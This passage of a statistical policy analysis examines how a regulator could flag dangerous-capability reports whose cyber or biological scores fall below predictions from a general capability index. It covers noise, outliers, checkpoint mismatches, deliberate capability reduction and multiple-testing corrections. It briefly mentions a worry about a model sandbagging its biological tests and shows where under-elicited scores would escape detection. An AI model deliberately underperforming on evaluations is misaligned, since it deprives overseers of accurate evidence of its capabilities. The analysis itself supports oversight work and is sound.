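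The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the calculation is exact only for the height of the line. The effect on the slope depends on how each developer's models are spread from weak to strong. The slope may change little if every developer has both weak and strong models in the set, because a tendency shared by all of a developer's models raises or lowers their scores together. But if one developer built most of the strong models and another built most of the weak ones, the fitted slope would include any difference between the two developers.

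The regulator could also use the correlation by comparing a new model with the same developer's earlier ones. With a correlation of 0.5 and three earlier models, and ignoring error in the line, the spread of the new model's residual around its best prediction falls from 0.6 to about 0.47 logits. The prediction would move three-quarters of the way from the line towards the developer's average residual. However, if a developer had always under-tested, its past reports would lower the prediction for its new model. To make this adjustment, the regulator would need some independent evidence that the earlier scores were adequate.

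### Noise from small tests

Many cyber tests have few tasks, so chance has a noticeable effect on the score. If a model has the same independent chance p of solving each of N tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p) / N). Dividing by p(1 − p) converts this to logits:

sampling noise in logits = 1 / √(N × p × (1 − p))

A score of 77% on 40 tasks has a standard error of 0.38 logits from sampling noise. Epoch AI's survey of cyber tests gives the number of tasks in several of them, so the noise in their scores can be calculated.

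| Test | Number of tasks | Sampling noise at a score of 77%, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks) | 15 | 0.61 |
| Cybench | 40 | 0.38 |
| SCONE-Bench (flawed financial contracts) | 405 | 0.12 |
| CyberGym (known software flaws) | 1,507 | 0.06 |

These figures are upper estimates of how much a score would change if the developer ran the same test again, because real tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model that always solves the same 31 of 40 tasks and no others gets 77.5% every time. Developers can also reduce the noise by averaging several runs. Ten runs would lower the figure for Cybench from 0.38 to about 0.12.

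Whether the regulator should add this noise to the formula depends on where s came from. If the reference models took the same 40-task test with the same number of runs, s already includes the noise, because chance also moved their scores around the line. Adding it again would lower the limit too far and cause more misses. If s came from a much larger test, it includes little of the noise, and adding 0.38 logits for the new model's score would lower the 5% limit from 47% to about 43%.

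The same calculation roughly shows how much a longer test would help. If 0.38 of the 0.6 logits in the worked example were sampling noise, removing it would leave √(0.6² − 0.38²), or about 0.47. The 5% limit would then rise to about 54%, almost as high as with unlimited reference models. Asking developers to run each task more times may well be easier than finding more frontier models.

The noise in logits is also larger at low scores. On a 40-task test, it is 0.67 logits at a score of 6%, the prediction for the weakest reference model. That is more than the total scatter of 0.6 in the worked example, so a single s cannot be right for every model on such a test. Epoch AI allows for a similar effect in the ECI. Its assumed noise shrinks in percentage points as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%, but it grows in logits and is about twice as large at 6% as at 50%. A regulator could follow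 this approach and give the weaker models less weight when fitting the line.

### Error in the general capability index

The formula treats the new model's index value as exact, although it is itself an estimate from noisy benchmarks. A benchmark works like a sensor with a limited range. The error in its reading of a model's capability is

error in index points = noise of the score in logits / slope of the benchmark

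Before it looks at the data, Epoch AI assumes that a typical benchmark has noise of roughly 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, or 0.4 logits. With that noise, a single 50% score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) would locate a model to within about 2 index points. The error for WeirdML (slope 0.08) would be 5 points. At a score of 95%, the error for ARC-AGI would grow to more than 4 points, because scores barely rise with capability near the top of the curve. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after any rescaling of the benchmark.

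Combining many benchmarks makes the index more precise than any one of them. But fewer benchmarks are useful for the strongest models, which get nearly everything right on the older ones. Before Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026, it gave Claude Fable 5 an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The standard error was therefore about 2 points, or 0.29 logits on the worked example's line. For the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, it was about 1.3 points, or 0.19 logits.

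Part of this error is already included in s, because the reference models' index values are also slightly wrong, which moves the points sideways and scatters them more around the line. Only the difference between the new model's error and theirs is missing from s. If the reference models had index errors like Claude Opus 4.8's and the new model had one like Claude Fable 5's, the 5% limit would fall from 47% to about 45%. This correction is small compared with the effect of having six models instead of twelve.

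Revisions to the index can matter more. Epoch AI estimates all values together, so a model's ECI may change when new results arrive for other models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra at 166, and Bogaart and colleagues later put it at 169. A change of method may explain some of the difference. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates, but Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

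In the worked example, a 3-point upward revision would raise the new model's predicted score from 77% to 84% and the 5% limit from 47% to 56%. The same reported score of 50% would pass before the revision and be flagged after it, so the regulator should decide in advance which version of the index it will use.

Even small technical choices may affect the result. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new index depends noticeably on replacing 100% scores with 99.9%. If so, this would matter most for strong models, which have the most perfect scores.

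### Conformal prediction and its floor

With twelve reference models, the 1% limit is 3.4 residual standard deviations below the prediction. Twelve models are far too few to show whether honest scores fall that low once in a hundred reports or once in twenty, so the 1% figure comes almost entirely from assuming a normal distribution. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) makes the general point that where data are rare, a model's assumption about uncertainty determines the answer.

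Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by ranking the residuals. It assumes only that the new model and the reference models are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their residuals is equally likely. With twelve reference models and one new one, the new model has a 1 in 13 chance of having the lowest residual. A regulator who flags a report only when the new model has the lowest residual will therefore flag 7.7% of reports on adequately elicited models, whatever the shape of the distribution.

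The regulator cannot make this rule stricter, because no rank is lower than last. In general, with n reference models, the regulator cannot state a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it never flags anything.

| Reference models | Lowest stated rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14.3% |
| 12 | 7.7% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

The 15 models with an ECI of at least 155 would be too few to establish a 5% false-alarm rate without assuming a normal distribution, even if they had all taken the same hacking test and came from unrelated developers. A regulator who claims a 5% or 1% rate with twelve models is relying on that assumption.

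The ranking also has to treat all models alike. A line fitted to the reference models passes closer to them than it would to a new model, so comparing their residuals with the new model's residual is unfair to the developer. One solution is to fit the line to half of the reference models and rank the new model against the other half, but this leaves only six models for the ranking and raises the lowest possible false-alarm rate to 14.3%. Another is to include the new model when fitting the line, which keeps all twelve reference models available for the ranking.

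Neither solution helps much if the new model has set a record. Exchangeability requires that the new model could just as well have been any of the thirteen, but the regulator knows it is at the far end of the line, where an error in the slope affects the prediction most. In the worked example, the typical prediction error at 165 is 0.73 logits, while the reference models' residuals around their own fitted line are typically about 0.55. If the regulator flagged every report with a lower residual than all twelve reference models, it would flag roughly 13% of adequately elicited reports on a model at 165, instead of the 7.7% expected under exchangeability.

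The threshold also depends heavily on a single reference model, the one with the lowest residual. If that model was under-elicited, a new model would have to score even further below its predicted value before the regulator flagged its report.

### Scores near the ends of the scale

The S-curve runs from 0% to 100%, but some tests have a lower maximum. In ExploitGym, models try to exploit 898 real software flaws, and its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them permit the required attack. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as the maximum score, which makes a raw score of 50% equivalent to 77%. In the worked example, the reported score is 50% and the predicted score is 77%, so a regulator who used the wrong maximum could find a residual of 1.2 logits even if the model performed as predicted.

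A model with a low enough predicted score cannot be flagged, whatever it actually scores. A model with a chance p of solving each of N tasks scores zero with probability (1 − p)^N. The weakest reference model in the worked example has a predicted score of 6%. On a 40-task test, a typical model of that strength would score zero about 7% of the time, so even the lowest possible score would not be unusual enough for a flag at a 5% stated rate.

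The next table shows how high the predicted score must be before a score of zero justifies a flag at that rate. These values are for an exact prediction, so the real ones are higher. For example, an added scatter of 0.6 logits between models raises the value for 40 tasks from 7% to about 10%.

| Number of tasks | Lowest predicted score at which a zero can be flagged |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
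| 40 | 7% |
| 405 | 0.7% |

Published results on CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular, show how this could arise. Models have to carry out long attacks, and only complete successes count. Epoch AI has collected results that include 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the figures from different developers are comparable.

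The two zeros are not a reason to suspect Google or Meta of poor testing. Their models both had an ECI of about 153, roughly 5 points below Claude Opus 4.8. If scores on this test rose by 0.15 logits per index point, as in the worked example, a line through Claude Opus 4.8's result would predict scores of 8% to 9% for the Google and Meta models. A model with an 8% chance of solving each task would score zero on a 20-task test 19% of the time. The prediction is also very uncertain, because it relies on one model's result and a slope taken from the worked example.

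Zeros also make poor reference data. If the regulator replaced both zeros with 0.1%, the line from them to Claude Opus 4.8 would rise by about 1.1 logits per index point. With 1%, it would rise by about 0.6. Both slopes are much steeper than those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and they differ only because of the replacement value. The regulator could avoid choosing one by fitting the curve directly to the numbers of solved and failed tasks, but it still could not tell whether a model that scored zero had nearly succeeded or had no chance.

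Partial credit would make under-elicited results easier to flag. The UK AI Security Institute reports the average number of steps that a model completes in the institute's simulated network attacks, and ExploitBench gives points for up to 16 stages of an exploit. A model that never finishes an attack can still score well above zero on such tests, so an under-elicited result has room to fall below the limit. If a test counts only complete successes, the regulator would have to ask the developer for these intermediate results.

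## Why honest reports are flagged more often than the stated rate

The stated rate is correct only if honest scores scatter around the regulator's line in the way the formula assumes. But an honestly tested model can score below its prediction for reasons other than chance. Many of these reasons lower the expected score, and actual scores then scatter around that lower value. The table shows the effect in the worked example, which has twelve reference models and a new model at 165.

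| Expected honest score, in logits below the line | False alarms at a 5% stated rate | False alarms at a 1% stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 8% |
| 1 | 36% | 13% |

At a stated rate of 5%, a report is flagged if its score is more than about 1.32 logits below the prediction. If an honest report's expected score is already 0.5 logits below the prediction, a further chance drop of 0.82 logits is enough to reach that limit, and this is only slightly more than the typical prediction error of 0.73. The calculation also allows for error in the regulator's estimate of the scatter.

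Shifts from separate causes add up in logits, so two shifts of 0.25 logits each raise the false-alarm rate from the stated 5% to 16%. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms in every row, but the real rate is then a larger multiple of the stated rate. With a shift of 1 logit, the real rate is about 7 times a stated rate of 5% and 13 times a stated rate of 1%.

### Developers and models with a weak side

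Residuals on ordinary benchmarks suggest that developers have different strengths. In the example, the regulator will flag about 16% of an honest developer's reports if the developer's models score on average 0.5 logits below the line on a hacking test, and about 1% if they score 0.5 logits above it.

The 16% figure holds if the developer's models scatter by the full 0.6 logits around their own average. If half of the variance the regulator measured comes from differences between developers, each developer's models scatter less and the figure is about 12%. The average false-alarm rate over all developers could then stay near 5% while a few developers received most of the false alarms.

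Two models from the same developer can also differ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July, compares the model with Claude Mythos 5. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which uses internal benchmark results, Claude Opus 5 scores 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Claude Mythos 5 scores 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), so a regulator would predict nearly the same hacking score for both.

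| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash | 79.4% | 80% | 0.04 |
| ExploitBench: exploit stages reached, with prompts to keep trying | 70% | 78% | 0.42 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks completed | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.56 |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 52.4% | 88.4% | 1.93 |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are almost equally good at finding flaws, but Claude Opus 5 is much worse at turning them into working attacks. Their scores on the Firefox test differ by more than the 1.32 logits between prediction and limit in the worked example. The regulator would flag Claude Opus 5's report if the prediction line passed through Claude Mythos 5's score, but not if it ran midway between the two scores.

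Anthropic's innocent explanation is that it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version of the model on simulated network attacks and found it about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. The model could do that well and still be weak at writing exploits, because the simulated networks contain flaws such as outdated software and reused passwords, whereas the Firefox test requires the model to build an exploit from a crash in the browser's code. A suspicious regulator might still take AISI's result as a sign that Anthropic's own scores are too low. An independent run of the Firefox test would be better evidence than Anthropic's explanation or AISI's result.

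### Outliers

The formula also assumes that honest residuals follow a normal distribution, in which very large departures are rare. Suppose instead that one honest residual in ten comes from a distribution with three times the usual spread, still centred on the line. If the limit is z usual spreads below the prediction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

false-alarm rate = 0.9 × Φ(−z) + 0.1 × Φ(−z / 3)

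For a 1% stated rate, z is 2.33 and the real rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 22%, or about 3%. The unusual tenth of models accounts for about 70% of these false alarms. For a 5% stated rate, z is 1.645 and the real rate is about 7%. These figures use a normal approximation and don't include error in the line.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the regulator has already seen outliers. If the reference set contained them in the right proportion, the estimated spread would be 1.34 times the usual one, and the limit for flagging a score would be lower. Honest reports would then be flagged about 1.6% of the time at the 1% threshold and 3.5% of the time at the 5% threshold, so the second rate would be below the stated one. But there is a 28% chance that a set of twelve models contains no outliers, in which case the regulator has no warning that they occur.

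Ho and colleagues tested whether residuals from their own data were normal, with conflicting results. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution with a normal curve, found no significant departure (p ≈ 0.81), but the Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera tests all rejected normality. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is relatively insensitive to the tails, where a regulator would set the limit, so its result does little to show that the tails are normal. But the other three tests do not establish the assumed proportion of outliers, one residual in ten.

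### When one developer jumps ahead

A big advance by one developer can make its competitors' next honest reports look suspiciously low. Claude Mythos Preview may be an example. It was about 7 months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's cyber survey, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement came from its results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. It had nearly reached the maximum score on Cybench and CyberGym, so those tests had little room to show a lead.

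The ECI has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a 7-month lead is about 8 points, or 1.2 logits on the worked example's line. The residual would probably be smaller in practice, because Anthropic also places its Mythos models above the trend in general capability, and a regulator predicting from general capability would already expect part of the lead.

Suppose nevertheless that the strongest reference model, at 161, scores 1.2 logits above the old line and the other models are unchanged. This model is far from the centre of the data, so it pulls strongly on the slope. Its weight in the prediction at 165 is

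1/12 + (165 − 150) × (161 − 150) / 572 = 0.37

The prediction therefore rises by 0.37 × 1.2, or about 0.45 logits, from 77% to 84%. The jump also increases the estimated scatter from 0.6 to about 0.68 logits, which widens the interval, so the 5% limit rises only from 47% to about 54%. The regulator would flag about 10% of honest reports on models at 165 that had not made the same jump.

Whether to keep such a model in the fit depends on whether other developers catch up. If they do, the higher line is right, and a regulator who removed the model would miss more under-elicited reports. If they don't, a regulator who kept it would flag more honest reports just because other developers hadn't matched one competitor. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could be an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

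AISI's earlier estimate, from February 2026, was that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. When AISI left out any one model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A regulator could test its own fit the same way, and would have good reason to hesitate over a flag that disappeared when it left out one competitor's model.

### Mismatched versions of the model and the test

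Developers save and test several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview from the much stronger version Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. Some people concluded from its results that Mythos Preview was not a notable advance, although the April version was far better at writing exploits.

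The two checkpoints scored differently on The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. A news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gives 3 of 10 for the earlier one. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, the earlier one had never completed it.

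A rise from 30% to 60% is 1.25 logits. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the sampling noise in that difference is about 0.9 logits, so the real gap is very uncertain. If the real gap were 1.25 logits, a regulator who compared the early checkpoint's hacking score with the released model's general index would flag nearly half of such reports at a stated false-alarm rate of 5%. These flags would be false alarms if the testers had brought out everything the early checkpoint could do. But if a developer presented the early score as the released model's, the score would understate that model's hacking ability and the flag would be correct.

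Scores can also change with the version of the test. The CyScenarioBench scores of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 date from June 2026. A month later, Anthropic reported 47.0% and 24.4% for the same models, averaged over a subset of nine challenges. The choice of challenges is the most likely reason for this increase of 0.4 to 0.5 logits. If a regulator used the July figures as reference scores for an honest report based on the June version, the false-alarm rate in the worked example would rise from 5% to about 14%.

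Safeguards cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the model as somewhat better than Claude Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but comparable when safeguards are on. A score with safeguards on may be a poor measure of what the model could do without them. If the developer has clearly labelled the score as including safeguards, the regulator needs a second score without them rather than an investigation into concealment.

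### Inflated general scores

The prediction can also be wrong because the general capability index is too high. A developer may train specifically for the benchmarks in the index, or publish only its best results. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, but says the index may still overestimate models optimised for certain benchmarks.

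Ho and colleagues tested whether scores are inflated on benchmarks that developers optimize for. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. Using only benchmarks created since 2024, they estimated each model's capability once from the optimized-for benchmarks and once from the others. Estimated capability was on average 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for set, or roughly 3 points on the ECI. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences of that size fairly often, with an average p-value of 0.22. The result is weak evidence of inflation, though an average over many models could hide a larger effect in a few.

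If one developer's index were 3 points too high, the worked example's prediction would be 0.45 logits too high and the false-alarm rate would be about 14%. That is a pessimistic reading of the result, because the real index mixes both kinds of benchmark. Half the inflation would give a rate of about 9%. Inflation causes extra false alarms only when it exceeds that of the reference models. If every model's index were 3 points too high, the line would shift sideways by the same amount and the prediction would not change.

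This kind of false alarm is awkward for the regulator because the developer may have done something wrong, but not in the hacking test. Its hacking score would be accurate, while its general scores would be inflated. More elicitation on the hacking test would reveal no hidden ability, so the regulator would have to check the general capability index with benchmarks the developer had not seen.

### Deliberately reduced skills

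A developer may also deliberately make a model worse at hacking. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The company was restricting access to the stronger Mythos Preview and wanted to try new safeguards on a less capable model first.

Anthropic did not state the size of the reduction in its announcement, and the experiment may not have succeeded, but the outcome looks like what a successful reduction would produce. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a range of benchmarks and improved notably in advanced software engineering. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi describes its cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. If a new model were 4 index points above its predecessor but no better at hacking, its expected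 score would fall 0.6 logits further below the line. If the predecessor were on the line, this drop would raise the false-alarm rate in the worked example from 5% to about 19%.

Such a flag would penalise a developer for making its model safer. The regulator could ask developers to declare any deliberate reduction before they report their scores, but developers could also use a declaration to excuse poor testing. Fine-tuning the model on hacking tasks and testing it again would help to show whether the skill is gone or merely hard to reach. If a small amount of fine-tuning restored the skill, competent elicitation would have found it, and the low score would be under-elicited by the definition used here.

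If many developers held back hacking skills in their strongest models, the line would flatten at the top. If honest scores rose by 0.10 logits per index point above 161 instead of 0.15, a regulator who extended the old line would flag about 8% of honest reports at 165 and 17% at 174, rather than the stated 5%. The older reference models would not reveal the change, because they would all still lie on the part of the line before it flattens.

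### A false-positive rate measured by simulation

Ho and colleagues provide the closest thing to a measured false-alarm rate for a warning system built on this kind of index, but their detector is designed to find sudden accelerations in AI progress. They first generated artificial models and benchmarks from assumed trends, then gave each model scores, with normally distributed noise, on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated capabilities from those scores and fitted two straight lines to the strongest models over time, letting the data determine where the lines met. The detector flagged an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

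When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the detector still reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues call the detection method ad hoc and recommend using it only to prompt further investigation, alongside other evidence.

The 38% figure does not carry over to a flag for low scores. The artificial data had no developer profiles, outliers or deliberately weakened models, so those cannot explain the false positives. The decision rule is a likelier explanation. When a line with one bend is fitted to noisy data, its slope will often change somewhat at the best-fitting bend, and the detector's threshold was a ratio of slopes rather than a limit based on how often chance alone would exceed it. A residual-based flag has such a limit, and it compares one score with one prediction.

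A regulator who tried several reference sets or versions of the index, and kept the one that made a report look worst, would also flag more honest reports than the stated rate suggests. This is another reason to fix those choices in advance.

The regulator could also run the same kind of simulation on its own procedure, generating thousands of artificial honest reports with developer profiles and occasional outliers, and counting how many are flagged. The result would depend on the assumed size of those effects, so testing a range of assumptions would be more informative than testing one. If the simulated rate ran from 5% to 16%, for instance, the regulator could not honestly tell developers that the false-alarm rate was 5%.

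## Testing many scores in one report

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to one score, but developers publish many scores in each report. If a report contains 12 adequately elicited scores with independent residuals, the regulator has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of flagging at least one of them. Twelve such reports a year contain 144 scores, so the regulator should expect about seven false flags, spread over five or six reports.

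### How many scores a report contains

Some real reports contain far more than 12 scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results for 21 of the company's own dangerous-capability tests. Outside testers contributed nine more: six biological scores from the nonprofit SecureBio and three sets of cyber challenges from Irregular. Anthropic's joint system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, was published the same month and names at least eight dangerous-capability tests.

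| Domain | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own tests | GPT-6 Astra, outside testers | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 10 | 6 | at least 2 |
| Cyber | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| AI research | 5 | – | at least 1 |
| Influence campaigns | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | at least 8 |

If each score has a 5% false-flag rate and the residuals are again independent, an honest report with 8 scores would receive at least one false flag 34% of the time. The figure is 66% for 21 scores and 79% for 30.

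A fixed false-alarm rate per score therefore penalises developers for publishing more scores, and developers already differ widely in how much they publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four risk domains, including harmful manipulation. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Google published scores on three cyber benchmarks when it launched Gemini 4 Carbon.

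Some of these scores would be hard to use for a flag. OpenAI has four current tests for its highest level of biological risk, and their results are a rank correlation, an R-squared, a composite score and a log-likelihood. None of these is a share of tasks solved, so the regulator would need a different scale for them. Three of the four tests are also new, so there are few reference models for them. On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, which has no finite logit.

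Both companies' cards include ExploitBench, ExploitGym and a test of predicting how well modified virus shells package DNA, so these are the best candidates for a shared reference set. But results with the same name may not be comparable. For each software flaw in ExploitBench, OpenAI credits a model with everything it achieved over five attempts, whereas Epoch AI averages single attempts in its cyber survey.

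Twelve reports a year may also be a low estimate. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that four companies released between 9 and 18 November, although some share a system card.

### Rates per score, per report and per year

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false flag in a group of tests. The regulator has to choose the group, which could be all the scores in a report or all the scores it receives in a year. To keep the family-wise rate at 5%, the regulator can divide 5% by the number of scores in the group and use the result as the stated rate for each score.

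The next table applies this to the worked example. It assumes 12 scores per report, 12 reports a year and independent residuals. The flag line is for a model at 165 whose predicted score is 77%.

| 5% rate promised for | Stated rate per score | Flag below | Any false flag in an honest report | Any false flag in a year of honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each score | 5% | 47% | 46% | nearly 100% |
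| Each report | 0.42% | 23% | 5% | 45% |
| Each year | 0.035% | 9% | 0.4% | 5% |

It is most natural for the regulator to promise a false-alarm rate per report, because it decides report by report whether to open an inquiry. An honest developer could learn little from a per-score rate about its chance of facing an inquiry. With a per-year rate, the threshold for one developer would depend on how many models its competitors released. The yearly number is still useful for planning. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per report, 12 honest reports a year would lead to an average of 0.6 unnecessary inquiries.

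With the lower flag line, the regulator misses more under-elicited scores. Suppose a typical model would have reached 77% and the developer reports 31%, a shortfall of 2 logits. The regulator flags that score about 82% of the time if the false-alarm rate is set at 5% per score, but about 36% of the time if it is set at 5% per report.

Much of that loss comes from having only twelve reference models. With unlimited reference data, the flag line for a 5% false-alarm rate per report would be 41% instead of 23%, and the regulator would detect the same shortfall about 76% of the time.

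A false-alarm rate of 0.42% per score also depends heavily on the normal distribution, because a regulator would need at least 239 reference models to set that rate by ranking residuals instead. With one outlier in ten, as in the earlier example, the real rate per score would be about 2.3%, and the regulator would flag about 24% of honest reports with 12 scores instead of 5%.

### Three corrections applied to one list

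Statisticians usually describe these corrections using p-values. Here, a p-value is the chance that an adequately elicited score would fall at least as far below its prediction as the reported score did, if the formula's assumptions hold. In the worked example, a reported score of 50% has a p-value of about 6.5%.

A hypothetical report has 12 scores with these p-values: 0.10%, 0.43%, 1.3%, 1.6%, 4.5%, 12%, 21%, 34%, 48%, 62%, 77% and 91%. Without correction, a regulator using a 5% limit would flag the first five. The table shows the limits for those five under three common corrections.

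| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.45% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.42% | 0.50% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.42% | 0.56% | 1.67% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 0.42% | 0.63% | 2.08% |
| Scores flagged | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The regulator applies the Bonferroni correction, which is the division already described. It compares every p-value with 5% / 12, or 0.42%, and flags only the first score. The second score's p-value is above the limit by 0.01 percentage points.

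Holm's method starts with the lowest p-value and the same limit. If the regulator flags that score, it compares the next-lowest p-value with 5% / 11, then the next with 5% / 10, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Here the second p-value is below 0.45%, so the regulator flags that score too. The third is above 0.50%, so the regulator stops. The limit can rise because, if the first flagged score was under-elicited, at most 11 honest scores could still be falsely flagged. If the first flag was false, the report already contains a false alarm, and more false alarms do not change the family-wise rate.

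The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. The regulator ranks the 12 p-values from lowest to highest and compares the p-value at rank k with a limit of k × 5% / 12. It then finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and flags that score and every score with a lower p-value. Here, that rank is 4. The third p-value is above its limit of 1.25%, but the regulator still flags that score because the fourth p-value is within its limit.

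The limit works because a regulator that flags every p-value below some level L should expect at most 12 × L false flags. Setting L to k × 5% / 12 makes that at most 5% of k, so if the regulator flags k scores, no more than about 5% of those flags should be false.

If no score in a report is under-elicited, any flag is a false alarm. The false discovery rate then equals the chance of at least one flag, and all three methods keep it at or below 5%. When some scores are under-elicited, Benjamini-Hochberg catches more of them than the other two methods, but it also raises more false alarms.

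Holm's method and Bonferroni lead to inquiries into the same reports, because both start with the same limit. Holm can flag more scores within those reports, which helps the regulator choose which tests to repeat. Benjamini-Hochberg can lead to an inquiry when the other two would not, for example if two scores both have p-values of 0.8%.

Bonferroni has the practical advantage that the regulator can publish the flag line for each test in advance. Under the other methods, whether the regulator flags a score may depend on the rest of the report, which is harder to explain to a developer.

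Even if the regulator properly controls the false discovery rate at 5% in each report, more than 5% of its flags over a year can be false. If all 12 reports were honest, every flag would be false.

### Why residuals in the same report move together

The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold however the residuals are correlated. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent residuals and for some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg works for any correlation by dividing the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12, or about 3.1. It would flag only one score on the list above.

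The residuals in a report are likely to be positively correlated because the scores share several possible sources of error. One is the general capability index, since an error in it shifts every prediction for the model in the same direction. In the worked example, the error in Claude Fable 5's index would contribute 0.29 logits to the typical prediction error of 0.73 logits. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.29² / 0.73², or about 0.16, between the residuals.

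An error in the testing software, or harness, can also affect many scores at once. Later in September, OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's scores on its HealthBench evaluations because of a misconfiguration. Those are medical tests, but a similar mistake in a cyber harness could lower all the cyber scores. So could giving a model too little computing time on every test.

In one report, refusals affected several dangerous-capability scores. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some biological tests, and attributes this to safety training. It therefore also calculates an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct.

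| Biological test | Reported score | Refusals counted as correct | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 0.30 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 0.16 |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 1.65 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 0.61 |

The model would probably have answered some of the refused questions wrongly, so the true effect is smaller than these differences. But a regulator who used the raw scores could see four low residuals and treat them as four separate warnings, even though they share one cause.

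Mowshowitz (2026), cited earlier as thezvi, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next model in the series scored slightly lower on one group of biological tests while improving elsewhere. Mowshowitz mentions a worry about sandbagging, but says it comes more from general concern than from these scores. Because the tests share a subject and a testing team, several scores falling together is weaker evidence than the same number of independent falls would be.

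The next table shows how correlation affects false alarms for an honest report with 12 scores, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. It assumes normally distributed residuals with the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation between residuals | Chance of any false flag | Average number of false flags in a flagged report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.2 |
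| 0.8 | 16% | 3.7 |

The expected number of false flags is 0.6 per report in every row, so the regulator gets about seven a year, but correlation between the residuals concentrates them in fewer reports. At a correlation of 0.5, about 8% of honest reports would have three or more false flags, compared with 2% if the residuals were independent. A regulator who treated three flags as near-proof of poor testing would therefore be wrong four times as often as the independent calculation suggests.

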